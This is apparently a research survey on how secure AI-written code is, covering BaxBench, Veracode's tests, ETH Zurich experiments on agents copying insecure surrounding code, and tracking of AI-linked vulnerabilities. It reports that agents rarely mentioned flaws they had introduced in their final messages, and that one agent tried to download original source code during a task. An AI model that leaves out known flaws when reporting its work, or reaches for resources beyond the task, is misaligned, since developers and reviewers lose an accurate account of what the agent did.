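In total, attacks succeeded against 22 of the 73 working programs, or 30%. The true share of insecure programs may be higher because the study could not assess the security of some programs, including five in the first run. Of the other programs in that run, 39% were insecure. The results cannot show whether agents write safer code than a model given a direct request, because the programs were few and all in Python.

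These scores cover more than injection flaws. BaxBench's security tests include SQL and command injection attacks, but also path traversal attacks, in which a visitor requests a file outside the permitted folder, and checks for passwords stored as plain text. A model could avoid every injection flaw and still fail many tasks.

### New applications and more thorough attacks

Once a benchmark is public, its tasks can end up in the training data of later models. Von Arx and colleagues therefore built a system in which a language model invents applications and writes the tests and attacks for them. The system keeps an attack only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of a program and fails against a repaired version. They used it to create AutoBaxBench, which has 40 new applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again had the highest scores. The last column below is derived from the two before it.

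| Test set | Applications | Programs that worked | Programs that worked and resisted attack | Working programs with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 28 | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| AutoBaxBench, easy | 10 | 81% | 36% | 56% |
| AutoBaxBench, medium | 20 | 84% | 40% | 52% |
| AutoBaxBench, hard | 10 | 83% | 25% | 70% |

The model wrote working programs about as often as before, but far fewer of them were secure. Larger applications can't fully explain the drop in security, because scores were still well below those on BaxBench for the "easy" applications, which have a single endpoint each.

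The attacks may explain much of the difference. When von Arx and colleagues had their system write new attacks for the original 28 applications, the new attacks flagged more than twice as many working programs as the experts' attacks. They often tried more variations or tested for additional kinds of flaw. The researchers checked all 71 by hand and found only one unsound. BaxBench's original scores therefore probably made models look safer than they were, and a more thorough set of attacks might lower the AutoBaxBench scores too.

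*AUTOBAXBUILDER* also reports that coding agents performed slightly better than models alone but did not close the gap between working and secure code. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each produced working code in about 90% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure in only about a quarter. Those tasks are based on real vulnerabilities, so most ordinary code is probably less risky.

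### Veracode's tests of short pieces of code

Veracode has repeated the same test since 2025, so its results can be used to track changes over time. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), models receive 80 tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, with no instructions about security. The tasks cover SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection and weak cryptography. In each task, the model completes a block of code that can be finished securely or insecurely, and Veracode's own static analyser checks the answer.

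Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reports that the more than 100 models in the first study introduced a flaw in 45% of cases, a pass rate of 55%. By summer 2026, the average pass rate was 56%. Nearly all of the models' code compiled, according to Constantin's *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (2026), so they had little room to improve on syntax. The average pass rate rose to 62% in October 2026.

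These averages conceal very large differences between flaws. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, a software developer's analysis of the October results, gives these pass rates:

| Flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

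Models failed about one in six SQL injection tasks and more than four in five cross-site scripting tasks. Weak cryptography does not involve data running as code, so good results on cryptography tasks raise the average without reducing injection flaws.

Log injection is usually milder than the other two injection flaws. A log typically records one event per line. If a program writes a visitor's name to the log unchanged, a visitor can include a line break in the name and add a false entry, perhaps to mislead whoever investigates an attack. This does not normally run any code. Log4Shell was a different and much worse flaw, which removing line breaks would not have prevented. The 12.6% pass rate for log injection is therefore less alarming than the 18% for cross-site scripting, which can let an attacker act as another visitor.

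In October, models passed 31% of the Java tasks and between 57% and 64% of those in the other three languages. Java had also been the weakest language in 2025, with a failure rate above 70%. Veracode has no firm explanation. Models may have learned from many old Java examples, written before web frameworks escaped text automatically, or the Java tasks may include more of the difficult flaws. These results don't cover `eval`, which Python and JavaScript have, because it falls outside the four categories tested.

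Veracode sells code scanning, so it has a commercial interest in high failure rates. Vonk points out that the company's October post recommends a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanner over the best model without checks. This interest does not make the results wrong, but Veracode chose the tasks and used its own product to classify answers as insecure. Some warnings may be false alarms, particularly for log injection, because some systems remove line breaks when they write the log, and the scanner can't detect this from a short piece of code.

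Every task in the test offers an insecure choice, so the failure rates measure how often a model makes that choice, not the share of all AI-written code that has a flaw. If one function in 50 in a real project offered such a choice, a failure rate of 38% would mean a flaw in fewer than one function in 100. The test is better suited to comparing models and identifying the kinds of code that reviewers should read most carefully.

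### How much newer models have improved

Veracode called the October result the first meaningful gain since the series began. Vonk could reproduce the 62% from the scores of the 18 models on the leaderboard, but not from the other figures in the same post, which average 50.4% across the four flaw categories and 52.9% across the four languages. The number of tasks in each category could explain the difference, but Veracode's post does not include it.

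However, unequal numbers of tasks in the four categories cannot explain the six-point rise. No category rose by more than three points, so no fixed weighting could produce a rise of six. With equal weights, the average rose by only about one point, from 49.3% to 50.4%. The category figures may cover a different group of models from the leaderboard. By Vonk's count, Veracode also tested more models in October (18) than in July (11), so some of the rise may come from adding stronger models.

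The best scores have changed little in a year. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place in October 2026 with 73%, and Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) gives 72% for the previous year's leader. Veracode described the 73% as a record that beat a previous high of 68%, but 68% was GPT-5.5's score from the summer. The infographic also reports an average of 56% for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and 51% for others. Veracode suggests that this extra step works somewhat like a code review, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*.

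Larger models had almost no advantage in the summer, when Veracode reported averages of 53% for large models and 51% for both medium and small ones. In October, large models averaged 55% and small ones 51%. These differences are much smaller than the gap of more than 65 points between SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

BaxBench results are more encouraging. Attacks succeeded against more than half of the working programs in 2025 and against 30% in the October 2026 runs. The comparison is rough because the 2025 figure averages many models and languages, but it suggests that newer models write whole services more securely, even if they have improved little on Veracode's hardest tasks.

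### Why models avoid SQL injection more often

Models probably handle SQL injection well because SQL has a standard safe form, the parameterized query. The documentation for most database libraries recommends parameters, and they are convenient even for programmers who never think about attackers, because they also handle the apostrophe in names like O'Brien. A model that copies common practice will therefore often write a safe query without working out where the value came from. The fame of SQL injection can't be the whole explanation, because cross-site scripting is also one of the best-known web flaws.

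The safe form for cross-site scripting depends more on the surrounding program. In a browser, a script can display a visitor's comment in two ways:

```javascript
box.innerHTML = comment;     // treats the comment as HTML
box.textContent = comment;   // shows the comment as plain text
```

The second line is safe, but programmers need the first when the text contains formatting they want to keep. On the server, a template engine may escape the comment automatically, or the programmer may have to call an escaping function. A model given only a short block of code may not be able to determine which applies. Vonk suggests that models are learning the safe patterns from recent code, which would explain the small rise in that category.

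Vonk's own website was built with Anthropic's agent Claude Code. Its search page uses `textContent` everywhere except in one place, where it uses `innerHTML` to highlight the search term. That line is safe only if the search library has already escaped the text, and a reviewer can't confirm that from the line alone.

Preventing log injection requires even more knowledge of the program. A value may pass through several functions and a database before the program logs it, and no single safe logging function would prevent every case. According to Vonk's summary, Chris Wysopal of Veracode told TechTarget that a model must identify which inputs come from users and trace where they go. He did not think the gains on cross-site scripting proved that models could do this.

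If this explanation is right, the good results on SQL injection partly support the view that languages and libraries matter more than who writes the code. Database libraries made parameterized queries common, and both people and models copy common patterns. In that case, models may do worse on unusual queries, such as those that let a visitor choose the sort column, because parameters cannot replace column names.

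An agent with access to the whole repository could trace a value's path through the code, which a model completing a short block cannot. But existing code can also mislead the agent. In Sun and colleagues' web tasks, agents produced worse results when neighbouring files contained insecure code than when they wrote the service from scratch.

### Eval, shell commands and deserialisation

Data on the flaws that lead most directly to remote code execution are scarce. Veracode's tasks include no `eval`, shell commands or deserialisation. BaxBench includes some attacks on shell commands, but its overall scores combine them with all its other attacks. For three of BaxBench's applications, including one that searches files, the experts had also tested only for path traversal, and von Arx and colleagues' system added tests for command injection.

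In many programs, a simple safe alternative can replace each of these three features, so models should avoid the flaws fairly often if they mainly need a safe pattern to copy. But many scripts and tutorials build shell commands as strings, usually for a programmer who supplies all the input, and a model may reproduce that pattern in a web service.

There is little evidence on shell commands, but *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* found extra shell-command warnings in two models' C code. Although this finding may not apply to Python or PHP web services, it suggests that a model's high pass rate for SQL injection is a poor guide to how well it avoids other familiar flaws.

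### People who work with an assistant

Tests of models alone leave out the developer, who may correct a flaw or add one. In a 2022 experiment, Perry and colleagues at Stanford University gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, including one that involved a database, in Python, JavaScript and C. Some could use an assistant based on an OpenAI model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into rewording their requests tended to write code with fewer flaws.

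The experiment was small, and its result differs from that of *Lost at C*, which found little effect on security. This may be partly because Perry and colleagues chose problems in which security mattered, including encryption, while the students in *Lost at C* wrote a shopping-list program. Neither experiment is a good guide to current tools, since a developer in 2026 may ask an agent for a whole feature and read only the changes.

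No published study appears to have repeated the Stanford experiment with current agents. Better models should produce fewer flaws for people to accept, but the finding about trust could matter more as developers write less of the code. Vonk worries that reviewers who no longer see familiar mistakes will read less carefully, just when finding the remaining flaws requires following data through several functions. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers AI-written code in which the database queries are safe but another flaw remains, and measuring how often they find it.

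## What AI coding agents do when the surrounding code is insecure

AI coding tools are more likely to write a flaw when similar code nearby already contains it. Researchers first measured this in GitHub Copilot in 2021, and the ETH Zurich study by Sun and colleagues found the same effect in the much stronger agents of 2026. The effect was small when agents wrote new web services but large when they completed code in existing C and C++ projects.

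### Copilot and one example in the same file

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested the preview of GitHub Copilot released that June. They gave it 89 unfinished programs, each written so that an obvious completion could contain a well-known type of flaw. They collected up to 25 completions for each and checked them with the static analyser CodeQL or by hand. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. As in Veracode's tests, every task allowed an insecure completion, so the 40% figure isn't the rate for ordinary code.

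One part of the study tested how the rest of the file affects a completion. Copilot had to complete a Python function that removes an email address from a database of subscriptions. Pearce and colleagues wrote 17 versions of the file, including these:

| Change to the file | Completions open to SQL injection |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Misspelled words in names and comments | 13 of 23 |
| A comment claiming that an SQL injection flaw had been fixed | 12 of 25 |
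| Another function with a safe query | 0 of 18 |
| Another function with an unsafe query | 17 of 18 |

Changes unrelated to security also shifted the results, so small differences are weak evidence. But in the 15 versions without an added query function, Copilot's code was vulnerable between 16% and 57% of the time, far from the rates with a safe or unsafe example. Pearce and colleagues suggested that existing SQL code would most strongly influence whether Copilot wrote vulnerable SQL. Their evidence came from one task and one type of flaw, with a tool that could not explore a repository.

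### The same task beside secure or insecure code

Sun and colleagues tested agents that choose which files to read. They kept each task the same and changed only the security of related code elsewhere in the repository.

The 96 web tasks used 24 applications from AutoBaxBench, each in four frameworks. The agent wrote a new service in a folder beside up to five finished ones. It did not need these neighbours, but each could contain at least one type of flaw that the new service could also have. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of every neighbour, and both passed the same functional tests. They also ran each task with no neighbours.

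The C and C++ tasks came from five real projects: FFmpeg (video), Ghostscript (documents), libxml2 (XML), c-blosc2 (compression) and OpenSC (smart cards). For each of 20 known memory errors, the researchers removed the code around the error and asked the agent to write it again from a short description that did not mention the flaw. Each task had two versions of the repository, one where similar code elsewhere generally included the necessary safety check and one where it generally did not. The original project was sometimes the secure version and sometimes the insecure one. The researchers edited the similar code to create the other version, then confirmed that these edits neither caused nor prevented the target error.

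The score is the share of all attempts that work and also resist the known attacks. If 80 of an agent's 100 attempts work, and 60 of those 80 also resist every known attack, the agent scores 60%. For C and C++, the project only had to compile for an attempt to count as working.

Three agents, running Claude Opus 5, GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did both the web tasks and the C and C++ tasks. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did only the C and C++ tasks. Each agent made three attempts at every web task it was given and five at every C or C++ task, for a total of 288 web attempts and 100 C or C++ attempts per version of the surrounding code. The basic prompt did not mention security or tell the agent how to use existing code.

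### A small effect in web services and a large one in C and C++

The web results below are changes in percentage points from the score without neighbours. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published averages and gaps.

| Model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | about +2.8 | about 5 |
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
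| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

The loss for Claude Opus 5 is about six of its 288 attempts, which could easily be chance. The combined evidence is stronger because all three agents did worse beside insecure services and better beside secure ones.

In the C and C++ projects, scores were on average 35.4 points lower when the similar code was insecure. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, scoring 91% in the secure repositories and 42% in the insecure ones.

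These gaps combine the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones, because the researchers could not remove the related code from a real project without breaking it. The 35.4 figure should therefore be compared with the web figure of 7.8, not 3.4. Sun and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference arises because agents had to read the surrounding C and C++ code to do the task but could ignore the neighbouring web services. The scoring may also contribute, because a web service fails if any one attack succeeds. If an agent already leaves one flaw in a service, copying a second does not lower its score further.

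Agents tended to repeat the types of flaw in the surrounding code rather than write worse code in general. When the surrounding code had only flaws that could not occur in the new service, scores changed little and in no consistent direction. When the researchers introduced only one type of flaw into the surrounding code, that type became more common in the new code. The largest increases were in badly protected passwords, path traversal and cross-site scripting. SQL injection was not among them, perhaps because models tend strongly to use parameterised queries.

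### A missing length check in smart-card software

One of the C tasks concerned a function in OpenSC that prepares a new file on a smart card. OpenSC stores the file's path in a fixed-size array and keeps a count of the bytes in use. The function copies the path of the parent folder, adds a two-byte number for the new file, and increases that number until no existing file has it. If the parent's path already fills the array, the function writes the two extra bytes past the array's end. The task description covered all the steps but did not mention that the array might be full.

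OpenSC contains almost the same function for another make of card, MyEID. In the secure repository, that function returns an error if the path has no room for two more bytes, but the insecure repository lacks this check.

GPT-5.6 Sol found the MyEID function in both published runs and wrote that it would reuse the logic. It copied the block with the check in the secure repository, and wrote the same steps without the check in the insecure one. Both versions compiled, but only the one without the check crashed on the input known to trigger the original error.

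Reusing the MyEID code was a sensible way to do the task, and a human programmer might well have done the same. The copied lines also look normal, because the mistake is a missing check. A reviewer who compared the new function with the neighbouring one would find that they matched.

### Instructions to follow the style or be careful

Developers often ask an agent to match a project's existing style. Sun and colleagues found that this instruction made agents copy the surrounding code more, whether it was secure or insecure. In the web tasks, GLM 5.3's loss beside insecure services grew from 4.5 to 9 points, while secure services helped all three agents more than they had without the instruction. In the C and C++ tasks, the gap widened for every agent, to between 39 and 55 points. With the instruction, five neighbouring web services also had a larger effect than one, both when they were secure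 and when they were insecure.

Warning agents to be careful with existing code and not to copy its bugs had mixed results in the web tasks. Compared with the basic prompt, the warning removed the loss for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Secure neighbouring code also helped less under the warning than when agents were told to follow its style. The agents apparently relied less on existing code in general, instead of identifying the unsafe parts.

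A general reminder to follow good security practice raised scores substantially even without neighbours. In the C and C++ tasks, it brought GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% in the secure repositories and to 68% in the insecure ones, up from 42%. The agent still reproduced a known memory error in about a third of its attempts in the insecure repositories. With either the warning or the reminder, every agent still scored between 11 and 32 points lower in the insecure repositories than in the secure ones. The warning narrowed this gap more for the two OpenAI models, and the reminder narrowed it more for the other three.

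### Agents' reviews of their own code

The researchers also asked three of the agents about C and C++ code in which the agents had reproduced the target flaw. In one copy of each conversation, they asked whether the code contained any bugs, and in another, why the agent had written it that way. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of reviews. General warnings and unrelated bugs did not count. In 76.5% of explanations, the agents attributed their choice to similar code with a similar flaw.

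| Model | Cited similarly flawed code as the reason | Named the flaw when asked to review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.8% | 75.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 75.8% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.0% | 64.2% |

Each percentage is based on at most 60 pieces of code, and probably only about 30, so the differences between models are not meaningful. An explanation given afterwards may also be inaccurate, but this one agrees with the experiment, in which changing the similar code changed the result.

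Agents seldom raised the problem unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the target flaw in 11.8% of the final messages that accompanied vulnerable code, Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three models never did. A developer who read only the final message would almost always have missed the flaw. Two language models classified the messages, and their judgements agreed closely.

The reviews show that the models often had the knowledge to avoid the mistake. It is unclear how well self-review would work in practice, because all the reviewed code was vulnerable and the study did not measure false alarms. Asking the agents about bugs may also have made them look harder than they normally would.

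### How far the ETH Zurich results apply

The C and C++ tasks were a highly selected sample. The researchers started with 1,507 known vulnerabilities and kept the 804 whose fix changed a single function. An automatic search found sufficiently similar code elsewhere in the project for 253 of these. The researchers reviewed about 50 by hand and used 20. The 35-point gap therefore applies to code with a close parallel in the same project, which may be only a minority of security-critical code. Large codebases do contain many such parallels, for instance when a project supports dozens of similar file formats or devices.

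The researchers classed each original project as secure or insecure by which pattern was more common in the similar code, so it could contain some examples of the other kind. Only the edited version of each project was uniform. The gap between entirely secure and entirely insecure code might therefore be somewhat larger than 35 points.

The C and C++ tasks tested function only by checking that the code compiled, so some code may have counted as a success without working. This makes the absolute scores uncertain, but it probably matters less for the gap between the two versions, because the same test applied to both.

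The models may have seen the original projects during training. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to download the original source in half of its attempts, but the downloads failed because it had no network access. In GLM 5.3's case, 64% of its reasoning records refer to remembering the original code. If some agents did remember the correct code, the bad examples still had an effect.

The study shows that agents inherit flaws from a codebase, but nobody gave programmers the same 20 pairs of tasks, so it can't show whether agents do this more often than people.

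### Repository tests with stronger checks of function

*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weak test of function by testing both whether the code works and whether a known attack succeeds. Its 145 tasks come from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects and seven languages. For 74 tasks, similar insecure code was available from the same project, and the researchers added one example of it to a prompt that already contained the correct safeguard, such as a bounds check or a permission rule. The share of programs that worked but could be attacked rose by 6.3 percentage points. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 points, so the longer prompt did not cause the increase.

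The 6.3-point effect is much smaller than the gap in the ETH Zurich C and C++ tasks, but it comes from adding one bad example while a good one remains. Removing a safeguard from the prompt lowered the share of working, secure programs by 3.9 to 8.1 points, depending on the type of safeguard.

Yu and colleagues also recorded what agents read. In three set-ups with the older models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, agents saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. Where the project contained an insecure example, they saw that example in 43% to 51% of runs. About 71% of their searches were for something related to the program's function, such as a file format, and 9% were for a security concept. This may explain why agents find insecure examples more easily than safeguards, since unsafe code for a similar job looks like the code they have to write, while the safeguard may be in a distant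 file.

One task involved OpenEMR, a medical records system in which any logged-in user could change a patient's record through one page. The rule on who should have permission was in a different page, and the most similar pages had no check. The models produced no secure versions in 18 attempts when given only the page to complete, but produced 12 when also given the rule. Four of the other attempts checked the permission only after the program had processed the request.

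*SecRepoBench* (2025), by Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, shows how much agents gain from access to a whole project, though it did not vary the security of the surrounding code. Its 318 tasks come from 27 C and C++ projects. The researchers checked that completed code worked by running the projects' own tests, and checked its security with an input known to crash the vulnerable version. The best agent, OpenHands with OpenAI's o3 model, wrote working code in 76.4% of tasks and code that was also secure in 53.5%, so about 30% of its working code still had the original flaw.

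On average, turning a model into an agent raised the share of working code by 18.3 points and the share that passed the security test by 14.5. The gap between the two gains was largest for GPT-5 with OpenHands, at 25.5 and 4.7 points. The most common flaw in the best agent's working code was a missing check. In the spelling checker Hunspell, for example, the agent did not test whether a position lay inside a word before reading there, although it could inspect the code that calculated the position. Shen and colleagues conclude that agents put function ahead of security. *RealSec-bench* (2026) similarly found that giving models extra code from the repository helped only marginally and inconsistently.

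Two other benchmarks use tasks on which programmers are known to have made mistakes. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* takes 186 feature requests for which programmers had originally written vulnerable code, and reports poor security from all 12 combinations of agent and model. For *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues rebuilt 105 C and C++ tasks from the points at which developers had introduced flaws. These tasks are realistic, but selecting them this way biases any comparison with people in the agents' favor. The original programmers failed every task by definition, so an agent that wrote secure code for even a few would beat them.

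### Suggestions based on recent edits

Copying also happens in editors that suggest the next change unprompted. These tools track what the developer types, deletes and views, combine this with related code from the project, and propose an edit that the developer can accept with the Tab key. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether insecure code in these sources reappears in the suggestions.

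In one test, the developer's recent edits contained an SQL query built by joining strings, while the code at the cursor used safe parameters. Zeta, an open model made for the Zed editor, suggested the unsafe form in 33 of 100 runs. Four complete editors, each tested on only ten cases, suggested it 55% of the time on average. The rate was 80% for Cursor, 70% each for GitHub Copilot and Trae, and 0% for Zed.

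Edits still affected suggestions after the developer undid them. When a developer typed a password into the code and immediately deleted it, Zeta suggested the password again in every run, and the four editors did so in 90% of cases. Some tools keep deleted text in the edit history that they send to the model.

The researchers designed each case to provoke a particular mistake, so these percentages do not describe everyday use. The SQL test had no matching runs with a clean edit history, which makes it weaker evidence of copying than the ETH Zurich experiment. The password test is more convincing, since the model is unlikely to have produced that exact password without copying it.

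Lyu and colleagues also surveyed developers, mostly at one large IT company, and kept 269 responses. About 81% said they had seen insecure suggestions, but only 12.3% said they specifically checked security when reviewing them, while 57.2% focused on whether the logic worked. If these answers are accurate, many reviewers would accept a copied flaw in code that worked.

### Whether copied flaws build up over time

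Sun and colleagues predict a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes another example for later agents to copy. The first flaw could come from an inexperienced programmer, a weaker model or an attacker, and it could lead even the most capable agents to write less secure code. Their experiments show that agents copy flaws, and the web results suggest that they do so more when they see more examples. But the researchers did not measure how many copied flaws survive review or later repairs.

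The cycle would not necessarily make a codebase ever more insecure, as a rough calculation shows. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 9% of its attempts in the secure C and C++ repositories and in 58% in the insecure ones. Suppose that these are the rates for entirely secure and entirely insecure related code, although some of the repositories may have been mixed. Suppose also that every failure is an insecure piece of code, that developers accept all of them and repair none, and that the risk rises in a straight line between the two results:

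| Share of existing related code that is insecure | Share of new code that is insecure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 10% | about 14% |
| 18% | about 18% |
| 50% | about 34% |
| 100% | 58% |

Under these assumptions, a project that starts out secure gets worse until about 18% of its related code is insecure, which is twice the rate at which the agent writes insecure code when all the examples around it are secure. A project that starts with 50% of its related code insecure improves towards the same level, because the agent copies only some of the flaws. In both cases, the number of flaws keeps rising as the project grows.

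The straight line is a guess. If one bad example has almost as much influence as many, the share would settle at a higher level. Reviews and repairs would lower it, and each repaired example would also make the next copy less likely. Finding the actual trend would require following real projects through many agent-written changes, which Sun and colleagues leave to future work.

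## AI-linked flaws recorded in real software

By late March 2026, researchers at Georgia Tech had traced 78 published vulnerabilities to code that AI tools wrote. The newest cases on their list were mostly in TypeScript, and faulty permission checks were more common among them than injection flaws. None was an ordinary memory error. Other researchers have scanned much larger amounts of AI-written code on GitHub, but most of those scans produced unconfirmed warnings.

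### From a security advisory to an AI tool's signature

In May 2025, Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) started *Vibe Security Radar*, a public list of vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. According to the project's description of its method, a program collects security advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities) from several databases and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw. It then uses `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to find where the faulty code came from. Finally, it searches that earlier commit for the signature of any of 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address.

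Suppose a fix changes the line that controls who may download an invoice, and `git blame` shows that the old line came from a commit that lists Claude Code as co-author. If that commit created the download page, the case probably belongs on the list. If it only renamed a variable on that line, the flaw is older and the AI tool didn't cause it. Language models classify such cases using the fix and the earlier commit.

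Attributions to AI can be wrong, and `git blame` can point to the wrong commit. Missing checks are probably the hardest flaws to trace, because a fix that only adds lines leaves no faulty line to look up. The test for inclusion is also fairly broad. According to the project's code repository, Georgia Tech SSLab finally asks whether AI-written code helped cause the vulnerability, so a case may also involve human mistakes.

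### 78 cases by March 24, 2026

The 78 cases came from 46,831 advisories published since May 2025, and 43 of the cases were rated "critical" or "high" severity. The monthly count rose quickly in early 2026, from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026). Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that the project had found only about 18 cases in 2025.

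The March figure covers only part of the month. It is part of a total of 74 cases that The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* (2026) dates to March 20. The later total of 78 runs to March 24, so it excludes cases from models and agents released since then.

The public list gives details of the ten newest cases:

| Type of flaw | Cases | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or faulty permission check | 3 | TypeScript |
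| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 2 | TypeScript |
| Requests to a company's internal addresses | 1 | TypeScript |
| Compressed file that uses up all the memory | 1 | TypeScript |
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | JavaScript |
| Acceptance of requests from any website | 1 | Go |
| Weak protection against physical tampering | 1 | C/C++ |

In this sample, only the cross-site scripting case is an injection flaw. The compressed file can make a program run out of memory, which is not a memory-safety error. Georgia Tech's description of the first 74 cases also includes command injection, along with login bypasses and requests to internal addresses, so the full list contains more injection flaws than this sample suggests.

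Ten cases are a small sample, and five of them come from OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent written in TypeScript. The mix of languages also reflects who uses AI tools, since C and C++ developers in the JetBrains survey used agents least. Even if AI made mistakes equally often in every language, most AI-linked flaws would currently be in languages where buffer overflows are rare.

The C/C++ case, CVE-2026-3503, is in wolfCrypt, part of the encryption library wolfSSL. The radar linked it to the AI agent Devin. An attacker with physical access to a small processor could disturb it during key generation, for example through its power supply, and corrupt a pointer or the starting value. The program's memory accesses are correct until someone tampers with the hardware. The flaw is that the code lacks protection against such tampering, which Rust's compiler would not have added either.

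### Why the count cannot give a flaw rate

Of the 35 cases in March, Claude Code wrote the code in 27, GitHub Copilot in four, Devin in two, and Aether and Cursor in one each. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the radar, told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code appears so often mainly because it "always leaves a signature", whereas Copilot's inline suggestions leave none. Claude Code is also very widely used, so these counts are almost no help in judging which tool writes the safest code.

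Zhao estimates that the true number of cases in open-source software is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700. The estimate rests largely on OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories and was apparently written mostly with AI. Its developers had removed most of the signatures, so the radar could confirm only about 20 cases. A multiplier of five to ten would mean that AI-written code caused 100 to 200 of OpenClaw's flaws, which is plausible, but nobody has checked the other advisories one by one. OpenClaw is also an extreme example, and the radar may miss a much smaller share of cases in other projects.

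The real number is probably higher than 78, though there is no reliable multiplier for estimating it. Only 24% of the advisories, about 11,200, had a fix that the radar could examine. The count also excludes flaws without a public advisory.

Zhao also warned against treating the low count as proof that AI code is safe. He told The Register that Claude Code alone accounted for more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. The count was 74 cases in about 50,000 advisories, and if those were all the cases, AI-written code would be "orders of magnitude safer" than human code. He did not find that credible and blamed the low count on gaps in detection.

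If Claude Code had caused 4% of the flaws in the 11,200 advisories with a usable fix, there would be about 450 cases, roughly six times the number found for all tools together. The gap is partly because a share of recent commits is a poor estimate of the share of code in which researchers are finding flaws. Many of the advisories concern code that people wrote years before Claude Code existed, and many of the new commits are in small personal projects that nobody checks for vulnerabilities.

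The rise from six cases to 35 doesn't show that AI tools became more dangerous either. More AI-written code produces more flaws even if the flaw rate stays constant, and flaws in code written in 2025 took time to find. Searches for flaws have also intensified. AI bug-finding helped raise the number of CVEs fixed per Linux kernel release from about 500 to nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026). A single project can greatly affect totals this small. OpenClaw supplied about 20 of the 74 cases, including five of the ten newest, and those five all have 2026 numbers.

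A fair comparison of AI-written and human-written code would need the number of flaws per thousand lines in each, for code of the same age in the same projects. No such count exists. Commits without an AI tool's signature can't represent human-written code, because many of them also contain AI-written code.

### Scans of code that developers credited to AI

Researchers can scan AI-written code directly instead of waiting for advisories. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments that credited an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT". They selected 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files, then removed those in which the search words had another meaning. The static analyser CodeQL found no weakness in 87.9% of the remaining 7,117 files.

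This result is much better than those from laboratory tests built around tasks where flaws are likely, although CodeQL will have missed some flaws. However, some of the 861 files with warnings had faults that barely affect security, such as failing to close a file. Schreiber and Tippe also counted all code after the comment as AI-written, but half of the first warnings were more than 43 lines below the comment, where a person may have written the code.

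CodeQL found weaknesses in 16% of ChatGPT's Python files, 9% of its JavaScript files and 2.5% of its TypeScript files. The Python files were not longer on average than the others, and CodeQL checked them for fewer kinds of weakness, so neither length nor the number of rules explains the difference. Schreiber and Tippe conclude that the language has more influence than the tool, but their data can't test this very well because more than 90% of the files came from ChatGPT. They also recommend Copilot for Python, reporting only one weakness per 1,739 lines, but their totals of 238 weaknesses in 38,697 lines give one per 163, slightly worse than ChatGPT's one per 229.

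Schreiber and Tippe left out C and C++, partly because CodeQL normally has to compile such code. Farhad and Dass (2026) examined those languages with simpler tools in *LLMVul*. They searched 1,200 popular C and C++ projects and collected 21,430 functions from commits that credited an AI tool, two-thirds of them from Claude Code. They counted a function as vulnerable if at least two of three pattern-based scanners flagged it, and 1,540 functions (7.2%) met that threshold.

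| Type of warning | Functions |
|---|---|
| Copying into a buffer without checking its size | 494 |
| Writing outside a buffer | 478 |
| Other dangerous function calls | 411 |
| Path traversal | 75 |
| Integer overflow | 45 |
| Shell command injection | 25 |
| Format strings and weak random numbers | 12 |

Buffer warnings account for 63% of the flagged functions and command injection for less than 2%. A gap in this direction is expected in C and C++, but the scanners probably exaggerate it because they mainly look for calls such as `strcpy`. They also analyzed each function in isolation, which can add false alarms. Two reviewers read a sample of 100 flagged functions without running the code and mostly agreed on which were vulnerable.

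The sample is also uneven. Serial Studio, a program for plotting sensor data, supplied 29% of all the functions. Of the flagged functions, 77 came from a repository where Google publishes demonstrations of vulnerabilities, so the dangerous code there may well be deliberate. Farhad and Dass did not scan human-written functions from the same projects, so the 7.2% figure doesn't show whether AI or people write more of these flaws.

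### Security changes that agents submitted

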